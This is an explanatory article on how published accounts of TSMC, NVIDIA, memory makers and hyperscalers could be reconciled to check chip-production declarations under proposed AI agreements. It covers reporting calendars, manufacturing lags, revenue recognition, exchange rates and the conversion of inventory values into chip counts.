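# Reconciling Buyers' and Suppliers' Disclosures in the AI Hardware Supply Chain

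## Who makes, buys and reports what in the AI hardware supply chain

In accounting, reconciliation means comparing two separately kept records of the same transactions and explaining every difference between them. AI hardware is well suited to this. An accelerator, a chip with attached memory built to train or run AI models, is sold several times between the factory and a data center. At each sale, the buyer and seller (the counterparties) record the same goods in their own books, and most of the large companies involved must publish accounts.

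Investors already read one company's accounts for hints about another's, and the same practice could help with arms control. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to know how many AI chips exist, and an obvious first step is for each to declare what its factories make. If a state or company declared fewer chips than it had made, could an outsider detect the undeclared production from its trading partners' accounts?

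### From wafer to data center

NVIDIA, the largest chip designer, designs and sells accelerators but has no factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, makes the processor on a silicon wafer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and HBM in a single package by a process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of proposals for AI agreements, see no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield.

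The package next goes to a contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), which assembles accelerators into servers and racks for other companies. The route to the customer then varies. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe customers who buy directly from the chip designer, from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or from resellers. A few big distributors supply the many small resellers around the world. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies. Smaller companies that rent out accelerators, here called AI clouds, buy many of the rest.

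Google and Amazon are hyperscalers that also design accelerators, largely for their own data centers. They work with partners such as Broadcom, which supplies Google's accelerators and reports revenue from them. A hyperscaler that installs its own accelerators records no sale of them, so its equipment spending has to be compared directly with the revenue of its partners and suppliers.

| Step | Main companies | What they publish |
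|---|---|---|
| Processors and CoWoS | TSMC | Revenue every month; fuller accounts every quarter |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Quarterly accounts, usually with HBM inside a wider memory total |
| Chip design | NVIDIA, AMD | Quarterly revenue, cost of revenue, inventory and purchase commitments |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Quanta, Wistron | Revenue every month; fuller accounts every quarter |
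| Server sales and distribution | Dell, Super Micro, HPE; TD Synnex, Ingram Micro, Arrow | Quarterly accounts; small resellers often publish nothing |
| Data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta; AI clouds such as CoreWeave | Quarterly capital spending, with accelerators mixed in among buildings and other equipment |

Most of these figures exist because securities law requires companies to report them. In the United States, the duty comes from sections 13(a) and 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, as Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) notes. NVIDIA, AMD, Micron and the four hyperscalers in the table must file Form 10-Q after each of their first three quarters and the longer Form 10-K after the year ends. Korean law requires quarterly and annual reports from Samsung and SK Hynix. Taiwan requires more frequent disclosure.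 Under Article 36 of its Securities and Exchange Act, a listed company must announce each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. Taiwan's TSMC and Hon Hai both had record monthly revenue in October 2026, at NT$586.9 billion ($18.0 billion) and NT$1.3 trillion ($40.1 billion) respectively, according to The Hill Ledger's *Hon Hai and TSMC post record monthly revenue* (2026).

Monthly revenue reports come out early but contain little detail. TSMC's *2026年每月營業額報告* (2026) gives only each month's unaudited total revenue and its change from a year earlier, without a breakdown by customer or product. The totals for July (NT$467.6 billion), August (NT$514.8 billion) and September (NT$511.9 billion) add up, within rounding, to the NT$1,494.2 billion in TSMC's third-quarter results. Those results also split wafer revenue by manufacturing process, with 33% from the 3-nanometer process and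 28% from the 5-nanometer process, as 황 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 10월 매출 5869억 대만달러 '역대 최대'⋯전년比 59.7% 급증*. Phone chips and AI chips can share a process, so the split does not show how much revenue came from AI accelerators.

American companies may report less often in future. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) to let companies replace their quarterly 10-Qs with a single half-yearly report. The rule was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) published a group of accounting professors' objections. It would not apply to foreign companies such as TSMC, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) expects many companies that switch to keep releasing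 important figures every quarter, at least at first. If a large chip designer switched and stopped releasing quarterly figures, anyone comparing its disclosures with its foundry's would have two sets of accounts a year from the designer and twelve revenue figures from the foundry.

### One sale in two sets of books

An invented example helps explain the accounting terms. A foundry makes 1,000 processors at a cost of $900 each. In March it delivers them to a chip designer for $2,000 each. By the end of June the designer has built 600 of them into accelerators, sold those to a cloud company for $20,000 each, and ordered another 500 processors for the autumn.

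| Event | Foundry's books | Chip designer's books |
|---|---|---|
| March: 1,000 processors delivered | Revenue $2.0 million; cost of revenue $0.9 million | Inventory rises by $2.0 million |
| By June: 600 accelerators sold | No entry | Revenue $12.0 million; cost of revenue includes $1.2 million for processors; $0.8 million of processors still in inventory |
| June: 500 more processors ordered | No revenue yet | Purchase commitments of $1.0 million |

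Revenue is what a company earns from its sales in a period. Cost of revenue is what it cost the company to make the goods it sold in that period. The designer bought $2.0 million of processors, of which $1.2 million was in its cost of revenue by June. The remaining $0.8 million was in inventory, the goods a company owns but has not yet sold. Companies carry inventory at cost and divide it into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. Purchase commitments are orders and capacity that a company has promised to pay for but has not received. They are not part of inventory, and companies usually disclose them in a note to the accounts.

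The cloud company records $12.0 million of capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. It will deduct this sum from its profits over the years it expects to use the machines.

Real accounts use the same lines with much larger numbers. TSMC's third-quarter gross margin was 66.4%, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電10月營收衝上5,868億元！再創單月歷史新高、年增近6成*, so its cost of revenue was about NT$502 billion. TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026.

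The companies in the example record the same processor differently, which causes a good deal of trouble later. The foundry carries it in inventory at $900 and the designer at $2,000, while the cloud company includes it in a $20,000 purchase that also covers memory, assembly and the designer's profit.

### Why proposals for AI agreements begin at the factory

No international agreement in force requires a state or a company to declare how many AI chips it makes. The eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 were all proposals. National export rules track chips that cross a border, but they do not produce a count of how many chips factories make. US exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves, and Avellar and Grunewald note that three government agencies can read those filings but the public cannot. Foreign data centers with a special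 US authorization must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

The argument for counting chips at the factory is that they are hard to find afterwards. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favored tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which house AI chips, and developers may be able to spread one training run over several sites. A stolen accelerator looks much like any other computer from a distance. Cutting-edge AI chips, by contrast, are made in fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip were monitored from the time it was made, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

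*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a model treaty that puts this into legal language. Under its Article VI, an international technical body would monitor the production, sale, transfer and installation of every new AI chip. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of processors and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chip was installed in a declared facility. Any plant that the body could not track would have to stop making AI chips. The article would normally allow sales between member states, which the body would track, but not sales to non-members. It also allows a ceiling on total annual production, which would require a reliable count to enforce.

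A declaration alone is weak evidence because the party that writes it may have something to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and it lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things outsiders could verify. The usual proposal is therefore to inspect chip factories. The 2025 version of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes inventory audits and inspections to check that a factory has the capacity it claims.

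Proposals also use financial records, though less often. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six track chip production and two include financial intelligence. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include financial intelligence in an early list of ten methods. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, and governments would monitor payments to known chip makers and compare them with customs data. They class it as a method a state can use without the suspected state's permission, and note that buyers could evade it by using shell companies. The commentary to the model treaty suggests that governments use distributors' sales records to find chips in their own countries.

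Published accounts play an even smaller role. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing. Their scheme relies on devices in and around the chips and on people such as whistleblowers, and they treat open-source information as one of several less robust supplements. Harack, Trager and colleagues are slightly more positive in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where they write that a state acting alone can learn the broad outline of another's investment in computing.

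That modest ranking looks right for anyone who already has inspectors inside TSMC. Accounts are more useful where access is missing or in doubt. They already exist without a treaty, and a company that wanted to falsify a sale in them would have to mislead its investors and auditors too. Its counterparty would also have to report the sale the same way. Accounts are less reliable as a check on resellers, shell companies and the chip makers that publish none.

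### The balancing rule

The comparison rests on simple arithmetic. For any company and any product, over any period:

opening stock + purchases = units sold + closing stock + scrap

A company that makes the product itself uses production in place of purchases. The chip designer in the example started with no processors, bought 1,000, sold 600 inside accelerators and had 400 left, so the unit counts balance. If every processor stays valued at its purchase price, the dollar amounts also balance, with $2.0 million in purchases equal to $1.2 million in cost of revenue plus $0.8 million in inventory.

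The quantity a seller delivers to a buyer must also equal the quantity the buyer receives from that seller. Applied in turn along the whole chain, the two rules imply that the number of processors a foundry makes in a year must equal the number in accelerators that reached customers, plus any growth in the stocks that companies hold along the way, plus scrap.

These comparisons work only when both sides use the same dates, prices and scope. A shipment that leaves in March and arrives in April can fall into different quarters for the seller and the buyer, and a processor takes months to manufacture before anyone sells the finished accelerator. The buyer may add freight and duty to the price the seller booked, or subtract a rebate. A supplier's total may also include sales unrelated to AI, as when new iPhones contributed to TSMC's record October. Honest accounts will therefore differ by some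 amount, called the slack, and a mismatch smaller than the slack is not evidence that either account is false.

Suppose the designer cheats by building all 1,000 processors into accelerators and declaring only 800. The foundry's revenue from this customer is still $2.0 million, but 800 processors at $2,000 each account for only $1.6 million. The remaining $0.4 million comes from the processors in the 200 undeclared accelerators. The designer could say that those 200 processors failed testing or are still in a warehouse, which an inspector could check. It could also say that it paid $2,500 for each processor, since 800 at that price come to $2.0 million.

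That last excuse works because accounts are in money and a declaration would be in chips. Converting between them requires the price of a processor, which is private to the foundry and its customer. It also requires a breakdown of revenue by customer, which the invented foundry supplied but TSMC's monthly report does not. An outsider with only the October total would be looking for a gap within $18.0 billion. One percent of that is $180 million, which would buy 90,000 processors at the invented price of $2,000 each.

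## Putting different reporting periods on one timeline

TSMC's third quarter of 2026 ended on September 30, and NVIDIA's third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on October 25. The accelerators NVIDIA sold that quarter contain processors that had left TSMC weeks or months earlier. An analyst therefore has to move both companies' figures to a common date before checking whether they agree.

### Reporting calendars

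Companies choose their own financial years. The table lists the quarter that each company closed nearest to September 30, 2026.

| Company | Financial year ends on | Nearest quarter | Distance from September 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix | December 31 | July 1 to September 30 | None |
| Amazon, Google, Meta | December 31 | July 1 to September 30 | None |
| Microsoft | June 30 | July 1 to September 30 | None |
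| AMD | Last Saturday in December | June 28 to September 26 | 4 days earlier |
| Micron | Thursday nearest August 31 | May 29 to September 3 | 27 days earlier |
| NVIDIA | Last Sunday in January | July 27 to October 25 | 25 days later |
| Broadcom | Sunday nearest October 31 | August 3 to November 1 | 32 days later |

Companies that end their financial year on a set day of the week occasionally have a longer quarter. NVIDIA's year ends on the last Sunday of January, and its last three ended on January 28, 2024, January 26, 2025 and January 25, 2026, according to the *Segment Information* in its accounts. The next ends on January 31, 2027, so NVIDIA's current quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Even if its weekly sales stayed the same, it would report 7.7% more revenue, which readers could mistake for growth. Micron's quarter in the table also has 14 weeks.

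The simplest way to correct for a calendar gap is to take a share of each quarter's revenue in proportion to the days that fall within the period being compared. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ended July 26 and $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25. The period from July 1 to September 30 contains 26 days of the July quarter and 66 days of the October quarter. Its estimated revenue is therefore about $111.5 billion, nearly 4% less than the figure for the October quarter.

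### From wafer to sale

Matching the calendars still leaves a lag, because a processor spends weeks in packaging, assembly and testing before the accelerator that contains it is sold. *Methodology*, from the research organization Epoch AI, sets out the manufacturing lags assumed in its estimates of how many components NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon use each quarter. These lags are typical durations from industry sources, and no chip designer publishes its own.

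| Component | Assumed time before sale | Range | When Epoch AI counts the component as used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 10 weeks | 8 to 14 weeks | The foundry completes and ships the wafer |
| HBM | 8 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks | The memory joins the package |
| CoWoS | 8 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks | The chip enters the packaging line |

Epoch AI chose when to count wafers and chips to fit the supply figures it compares them with. It estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which depends on shipments, so it counts a wafer when it ships. Public estimates of CoWoS supply give the number of wafers the packaging lines can take each month, so Epoch AI counts a chip when it enters a line.

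When the lag between production and sale is shorter than a quarter, one quarter's sales draw on two quarters of production. If a designer sells accelerators at a steady rate over a 13-week quarter and the lag is ten weeks, the accelerators sold in the first ten weeks contain processors made in the previous quarter, and the rest contain processors made in the same quarter. Epoch AI therefore assigns 10/13 (77%) of the demand for wafers to the previous quarter and 3/13 to the quarter of sale. For HBM and CoWoS, the same reasoning would give 8/13 (62%), but Epoch AI uses the simpler figure of two-thirds.

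If the designer sells 1 million accelerators in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next, the wafers that the foundry finished in the earlier quarter went into 3/13 of the 1 million and 10/13 of the 1.2 million. That makes about 1.15 million accelerators, 15% more than the designer sold in the earlier quarter.

The calculation requires the next quarter's sales, so the most recent quarter is always the least certain. To estimate what the four designers used in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI needed their sales for early 2026. AMD had already reported its sales. For Google, Epoch AI used a revenue forecast by Broadcom. For Amazon, it extended the 2025 trend to about 390,000 accelerators, give or take 30%. For NVIDIA, it used the inventory at the end of January. Some of that inventory came from components used after New Year, so Epoch AI acknowledged that its estimate for 2025 might be too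 high.

An inspector would face the same wait. With a ten-week lag, processors that TSMC finished by September 30 reach customers by December 9, in the NVIDIA quarter that ends on January 31. NVIDIA published its last two sets of results 31 and 23 days after the quarter closed, so its results for that quarter should come out in late February or early March. TSMC's revenue through September was public by early October, although its auditors' review takes longer. For example, TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) are dated May 15.

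For NVIDIA and TSMC, the calendar gap and the lag partly offset each other. With a ten-week lag, the accelerators that NVIDIA sold between July 27 and October 25 contain processors that TSMC finished between May 18 and August 16, a period that ended 45 days before TSMC's third quarter did. Because TSMC publishes monthly revenue, an analyst can estimate its revenue for that period. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) lists NT$417.0 billion for May and NT$442.7 billion for June. Adding 14 days' share of May's revenue, all of June's and July's, and 16 days' share of August's gives about NT$1,364 billion. TSMC's published third-quarter revenue, NT$1,494 billion, is 9.5% higher.

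An analyst who compared the two published third quarters directly would start with an error of roughly that size. The error would probably be larger for AI chips alone, because the rebuilt total includes all of TSMC's customers, and sales of chips for high-performance computing, the category that contains AI accelerators, grew faster than total sales. They rose 22% in the quarter, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026).

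HBM enters the package about eight weeks before the sale, and Micron, which has an unusual calendar, closed its books seven and a half weeks before NVIDIA did. If Micron ships its HBM shortly before packaging, the two published quarters almost line up after accounting for that lag, apart from Micron's extra week. The matching period for Samsung and SK Hynix ended on August 30, a month before their quarter closed, and neither company publishes the monthly revenue needed to reconstruct it.

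### When a company records a sale

Two companies with the same fiscal calendar can still record the same delivery in different quarters. Under the US standard, ASC 606, and its international counterpart, IFRS 15, a seller normally records revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer. Control means the ability to direct the use of the goods and receive most of the benefit from them. Signs that control has passed include the customer having legal title, physical possession, the risk of loss or a duty to pay, or having accepted the goods. The date of payment does not determine when the seller records the revenue.

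Shipping terms usually determine when the seller records a sale. The seller records it on shipment if title and risk pass when the goods leave its dock, or on delivery if they pass at the customer's door. NVIDIA's *Revenue Recognition*, a policy written under the older American rules, treated goods as delivered on shipment, provided that title and the risk of loss had passed to the customer. The buyer should add the goods to its inventory at the same time as the seller records the sale, even if they are still on an aircraft. A buyer whose system registers goods on arrival has to correct for those in transit at the end of each quarter, because failing to do so would put the purchase one quarter later than the sale.

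Some contracts let the customer test the goods before accepting them. If the seller can show objectively that the goods meet the agreed specification, it can record revenue without waiting for acceptance. Otherwise it records no revenue until the customer accepts. A processor that has passed a standard electrical test doesn't require the seller to wait. A new type of server rack that has to work in the customer's own data center may, and the customer might not accept it until weeks after delivery.

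A seller may also make a bill-and-hold sale, in which it bills a customer for goods that it still holds, for instance because the customer's data center is unfinished. Accounting rules allow the seller to record revenue before delivery only if there is a substantive reason for the arrangement, such as a request from the customer. The seller must also identify the goods as the customer's, have them ready to ship, and be unable to use them or send them to anyone else. The seller's reported inventory then correctly excludes these accelerators, even though they are still in its warehouse.

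Foundry work can raise the opposite problem, with revenue recorded before the goods are finished. A processor made to one customer's design is of little use to anyone else. If the contract also entitles the foundry to payment for work done so far, both standards require it to record revenue as the work proceeds, before the customer has a finished processor to put in its inventory. Anyone comparing two companies should therefore read the revenue policy in each set of accounts before assuming that "sold" and "bought" refer to the same day.

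These differences usually amount to days. They matter more when a company ships heavily at the end of a quarter, because an average day accounts for about 1.1% of sales in a 13-week quarter and the last day may account for several times that.

### Exchange rates

TSMC reports in Taiwan dollars and NVIDIA in US dollars. Nordqvist's figures show that TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was 50.9% higher than a year earlier in Taiwan dollars but only 41.2% higher in US dollars. The difference is entirely due to the exchange rate. TSMC's *Operating Results Review* gives an average rate of NT$29.91 per US dollar for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, revenue of NT$1,494.24 billion equaled $46.72 billion, which implies a rate of NT$31.98, 6.9% higher than the year before.

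Converting the 2026 revenue at the 2025 rate would give $50.0 billion, and $3.2 billion of TSMC's sales would seem to have no buyer. The effect is usually smaller over a single quarter. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) gives TSMC's growth from the second quarter to the third as 17.6% in Taiwan dollars and 16.2% in US dollars. But the rate can move faster than that, as it did between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when the average went from NT$29.91 to NT$31.01, a change of 3.7%.

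Exchange rates are public, so this error is easy to remove. Converting each month's revenue to US dollars at that month's average rate leaves only a small uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the days on which TSMC recorded its sales. The same method works for Samsung and SK Hynix, which report in Korean won. The timing calculations should then use growth rates in US dollars, because otherwise a fall in the Taiwan dollar will look like a rise in production.

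### The size of the timing slack

A mismatch in dates does no harm while sales are flat, because every 13-week period then has the same total. The error comes from growth. If sales grow by a fraction g each quarter at a steady rate, they grow by a factor of (1 + g)^(1/13) each week. A 13-week period that starts d weeks too late is therefore too large by:

error = (1 + g)^(d/13) − 1

| Growth per quarter | Dates off by 25 days | Dates off by 6 weeks | Dates off by 8 weeks |
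|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 11.9% |

The bottom row describes the present market, since NVIDIA's revenue grew by 18% in its second quarter and 20% in its third. An error of 8.8% is 88,000 processors for a designer that uses 1 million a quarter.

TSMC's monthly revenue can be used to test the formula. For growth of 17.6% and dates 45 days apart, the formula predicts an error of 8.3%. TSMC's third quarter also had 92 days, against 91 in the rebuilt period, which adds 1.1%. Together these give 9.5%, which matches the actual difference between the rebuilt and published totals.

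An analyst can correct for any gap whose length is known, such as the 25 days between two closing dates. The slack that remains after correction comes mostly from the manufacturing lag. If Epoch AI assumes a lag of ten weeks for processor wafers and the true lag is 14, the corrected dates are still four weeks off, which at 20% growth produces an error of 6%. For CoWoS, the true lag may be two weeks longer or shorter than assumed, which produces an error of about 3%. The error could be largest for HBM, at up to 12%, because the assumed lag of eight weeks is at the bottom of a range that extends to 16. Any HBM error would mean that the designer needed the memory earlier than the estimate implies.

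All this assumes that the lag stays the same. A change in the lag causes a larger but temporary error. If processors suddenly take 11 weeks to reach customers instead of ten, the designer has only 12 weeks' worth of accelerators to sell in that quarter, while the foundry still delivers 13 weeks' worth of processors. About 7.7% of a quarter's processors then appear to be missing, even if neither company's sales are growing.

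Changes of this size occur in ordinary business. TSMC (2026) told investors that its inventory rose from 80 to 87 days in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because it was starting production on its 2-nanometer process. The figure covers all of TSMC's inventory, so it is weak evidence about accelerators made on older processes, but it shows how much a supply pipeline can lengthen in three months. If the designer owns the delayed goods, they should appear in its own inventory figures.

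### Years and running totals

Adding four quarters together reduces the error from irregular delays. A shipment that slips from late September into early October changes quarters but stays in the same calendar year. Even if a whole week's output slips past December 31, it is 1.9% of a year's sales, compared with 7.7% of a quarter's.

Epoch AI's results show the benefit of comparing a full year instead of a single quarter. Epoch estimated that the four designers used 99% of all CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025. Its model repeatedly draws uncertain inputs at random, and in a meaningful share of those draws the designers used more capacity than existed. For all of 2025, the chance of that impossible result was about zero for CoWoS and 5% for HBM.

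Longer periods do not remove the error that steady growth causes, however. At 20% growth a quarter, ignoring an eight-week lag makes every quarter about 12% too large, so the annual total is also about 12% too large. Only shifting the dates before adding up the quarters removes the error.

A running total, which starts on a fixed date and never resets, helps distinguish delays from omissions. Suppose output is flat at 1 million processors a quarter and each processor takes ten weeks to reach a customer. After the first few months, the foundry's total exceeds the designer's by the ten weeks of output still in the pipeline, about 770,000 processors, and this gap stays constant. If the designer omits 5% of its processors from every declaration, the gap widens by 50,000 each quarter. A lag of 14 weeks rather than ten would explain at most 308,000 extra processors, and the omissions would exceed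 that number in the seventh quarter.

Goods already in the pipeline on the starting date will later appear as sales with no matching purchase, so someone has to count them at the outset. After that, the designer can still claim that missing processors are in production, but within a few months they should appear as sales or warehouse stock.

Rapid growth weakens this test. When output rises by 20% a quarter, the pipeline grows too, and so does the number of processors that four extra weeks would explain. If a designer steadily omits 5% of its chips, the accumulated omissions never exceed that number. The pipeline would level off only after growth slowed, while the omissions would keep accumulating, so a designer that began hiding chips during a boom could go unnoticed until the boom ended.

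## Working out what a chip designer bought from its inventory and commitments

Even with the dates aligned, an analyst can check a supplier's sales only against the buyer's purchases, which chip designers do not publish. But NVIDIA reports its cost of goods sold and its end-of-quarter inventory each quarter, and an analyst can work out its purchases from those figures.

### The purchases equation

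The balancing rule, rearranged and put in dollars, gives a designer's purchases:

purchases = cost of revenue + closing inventory − opening inventory

For the invented chip designer, the result is $2.0 million, the same amount the foundry booked as revenue. Scrap doesn't need a separate term because companies normally charge it to cost of revenue.

Write-downs also leave the estimate of purchases unchanged. A company must reduce the recorded value of its inventory when it expects to recover less than the goods cost. Suppose a new export rule stops the designer from selling its last 400 processors, and the designer writes them down to zero. Inventory falls by $0.8 million, cost of revenue rises by the same amount, and the estimate is still $2.0 million. If the designer later sells the processors to a permitted buyer, it records revenue but no cost of revenue, and the equation correctly shows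 no new purchase.

A charge for unwanted orders can make a chip designer's purchases look larger than they were. If the designer has committed to buy processors that it can no longer sell, it adds the expected loss to cost of revenue before any goods arrive. The matching entry is a liability to the supplier and leaves inventory unchanged, so an estimate of purchases that adds the change in inventory to cost of revenue will count goods the designer never received. The supplier may also book a cancellation fee as revenue, in which case the two companies' accounts would agree even though no chips were delivered.

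| Item | Effect on estimated purchases | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Write-down of goods in stock | None | None |
| Charge for unwanted orders | Too high | Subtract the charge |
| Assembly labor, freight and warranty costs | Too high as a measure of parts | Subtract them, if the company discloses them |
| Accelerators the designer keeps for its own use | Too low | Add their cost |

Assembly labor and freight are payments to other companies, but they don't buy any parts. Warranty costs are estimates of future repairs, which a company records when it makes the sale. The last row of the table matters most for an AI agreement. A designer that installs accelerators in its own data center moves their cost from inventory to property or research spending. That cost never enters cost of revenue, so an analyst who used the equation alone would miss those accelerators.

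### NVIDIA's purchases

NVIDIA reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on January 25, 2026, and a gross margin of 71.1%. Its cost of revenue was therefore about $62.4 billion. Inventory grew from $10.1 billion to $21.4 billion over the year, and adding that increase to the cost of revenue gives estimated purchases of $73.7 billion. The same calculation works for the next two quarters, using the balance sheet in NVIDIA's April 2026 quarterly report and the figures in its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

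| Period | Cost of revenue | Inventory growth | Estimated purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $62.4 billion | $11.3 billion | $73.7 billion |
| Quarter ended April 26, 2026 | $20.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $24.9 billion |
| Quarter ended July 26, 2026 | $24.1 billion | $5.8 billion | $29.9 billion |

Anyone who used cost of revenue alone would have missed 15% of the purchases in fiscal 2026 and 19% in the July quarter.

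The fiscal 2026 figure needs one large correction. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, an accelerator that NVIDIA sold in China, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge. The charge inflated cost of revenue, which fell from $17.4 billion in the April 2025 quarter to $12.9 billion in the July quarter even though revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion. Only $1.9 billion of the charge was a write-down of inventory, according to Epoch AI's dataset *AI Chip Components*. The other $2.6 billion was presumably for purchase obligations, which are H20 parts and manufacturing that NVIDIA had ordered but not received. Subtracting that $2.6 billion lowers estimated purchases to about $71.1 billion.

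That total covers goods from every supplier, including TSMC, and for every product, including networking equipment and gaming chips. NVIDIA's accounts do not separate accelerator parts from the rest. They do show costs from past acquisitions, but these were only $46 million in the July 2026 quarter, or 0.2% of cost of revenue.

In the last quarter of fiscal 2026, NVIDIA's cost of revenue was about $17.0 billion and its inventory grew by $1.6 billion, so it bought about $18.6 billion of goods and services. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA used $13.4 billion of processors, HBM, CoWoS packaging and smaller parts in the last quarter of calendar 2025, or about 72% of those purchases. This share is approximate, partly because the two quarters end 25 days apart. Epoch AI also based part of its estimate on NVIDIA's inventory, so comparing the two figures is not an independent check on either.

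### From dollars to chips

A declaration under an agreement would count chips, so the analyst has to convert the dollar value of inventory into a number of chips. Epoch AI first estimates how much of that value is for accelerators, then divides that amount by the bill of materials, which is the estimated cost of the parts and manufacturing steps in one accelerator.

For the first step, Epoch AI assumes that accelerators make up the same share of NVIDIA's inventory as of its revenue, 70% to 80%. NVIDIA's inventory in January 2026 was $21.4 billion, so the two ends of that range differ by $2.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates the bill of materials for an H200, a later and more powerful accelerator than the H20, at $3,480. At that cost, $2.1 billion would cover about 600,000 H200s.

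The bill of materials follows this formula:

cost per accelerator = (processor + HBM) ÷ packaging yield + CoWoS + other parts

Packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work. A failed package usually ruins the processor and memory inside it, so the cost of each working accelerator includes a share of the cost of the failures. The example below uses Epoch AI's typical prices for a 5-nanometer wafer and a packaging wafer, with invented figures for the accelerator.

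| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | $17,500 wafer ÷ 50 working processors | $350 |
| HBM | 100 gigabytes at $15 each | $1,500 |
| Packaging losses | ($350 + $1,500) ÷ 0.95, less the original $1,850 | $97 |
| CoWoS | $12,000 packaging wafer ÷ 30 working packages | $400 |
| Other parts | Fixed allowance | $400 |
| Total | | $2,747 |

A designer holding $1 billion of these accelerators in finished goods would have about 364,000 of them. Dividing by the selling price instead of the cost would understate the count by a factor of four at NVIDIA's recent gross margin of about 75%.

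Memory is the largest cost in the example, as it is in practice. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 60% of what the four largest designers spent on accelerator components in 2025. If the price of HBM rose by half, the example's cost per accelerator would rise to $3,536, and the same $1 billion would represent 22% fewer accelerators. An analyst who kept using last year's memory price would mistake the price increase for growth in the stockpile.

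### What is in each inventory category

The three inventory categories have to be converted into chip counts separately, because a dollar of inventory represents a different number of chips at each stage of production.

| Category | NVIDIA, January 2026 | What Epoch AI assumes it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | About half HBM by value, with a range of 30% to 70%; the rest is other parts |
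| Work in process | $8.8 billion | Processors awaiting packaging, and accelerators in packaging, assembly or testing |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Completed accelerators |

Work in process is the hardest to convert. A processor spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting after it arrives from the foundry, then about eight weeks in packaging, assembly and final testing. Epoch AI therefore assumes that 70% of the units in work in process have reached packaging, with a range of 55% to 82%.

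That range matters because a bare processor costs much less than a finished accelerator. In the example, $1 billion would cover 364,000 finished accelerators or almost 2.9 million unpackaged processors. If 70% of the units had reached packaging and already carried their full cost, $1 billion of work in process would contain about 493,000 units. It would contain 432,000 at the high end of Epoch AI's range and 599,000 at the low end. The best way for a designer to hide processors would therefore be to overstate how far along its unfinished goods were.

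The inventory mix also changes quickly. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that raw materials and work in process rose from 42% of NVIDIA's inventory in July 2025 to 59% in January 2026 and 78% in July 2026. Between January and July 2026, their value roughly doubled, from $12.6 billion to about $24.6 billion, while finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to about $7.0 billion. NVIDIA attributed the July quarter's inventory growth to the coming launch of Vera Rubin, its newest system. An analyst who divided all of the growth by the cost of a finished accelerator would have wrongly inferred a stockpile of finished chips, because NVIDIA mostly had parts for later ones.

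### The H20 and H200 stocks

The H20 write-down is a rare chance to test the conversion because it covered a single product, so there was no need to guess accelerators' share of the inventory. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion write-down by its estimate of the H20's bill of materials and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which implies a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 each. Separate reports of how many H20s the export restrictions had stranded gave the same range.

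The match is good evidence that the bill of materials is about right for an older, well-known chip, but weaker evidence about NVIDIA's ordinary inventory, which mixes several products at different stages. The match also depends on using the right part of the charge. Dividing the full $4.5 billion by the same cost would have given 1.4 million to 1.7 million chips, overstating the stock by at least 800,000.

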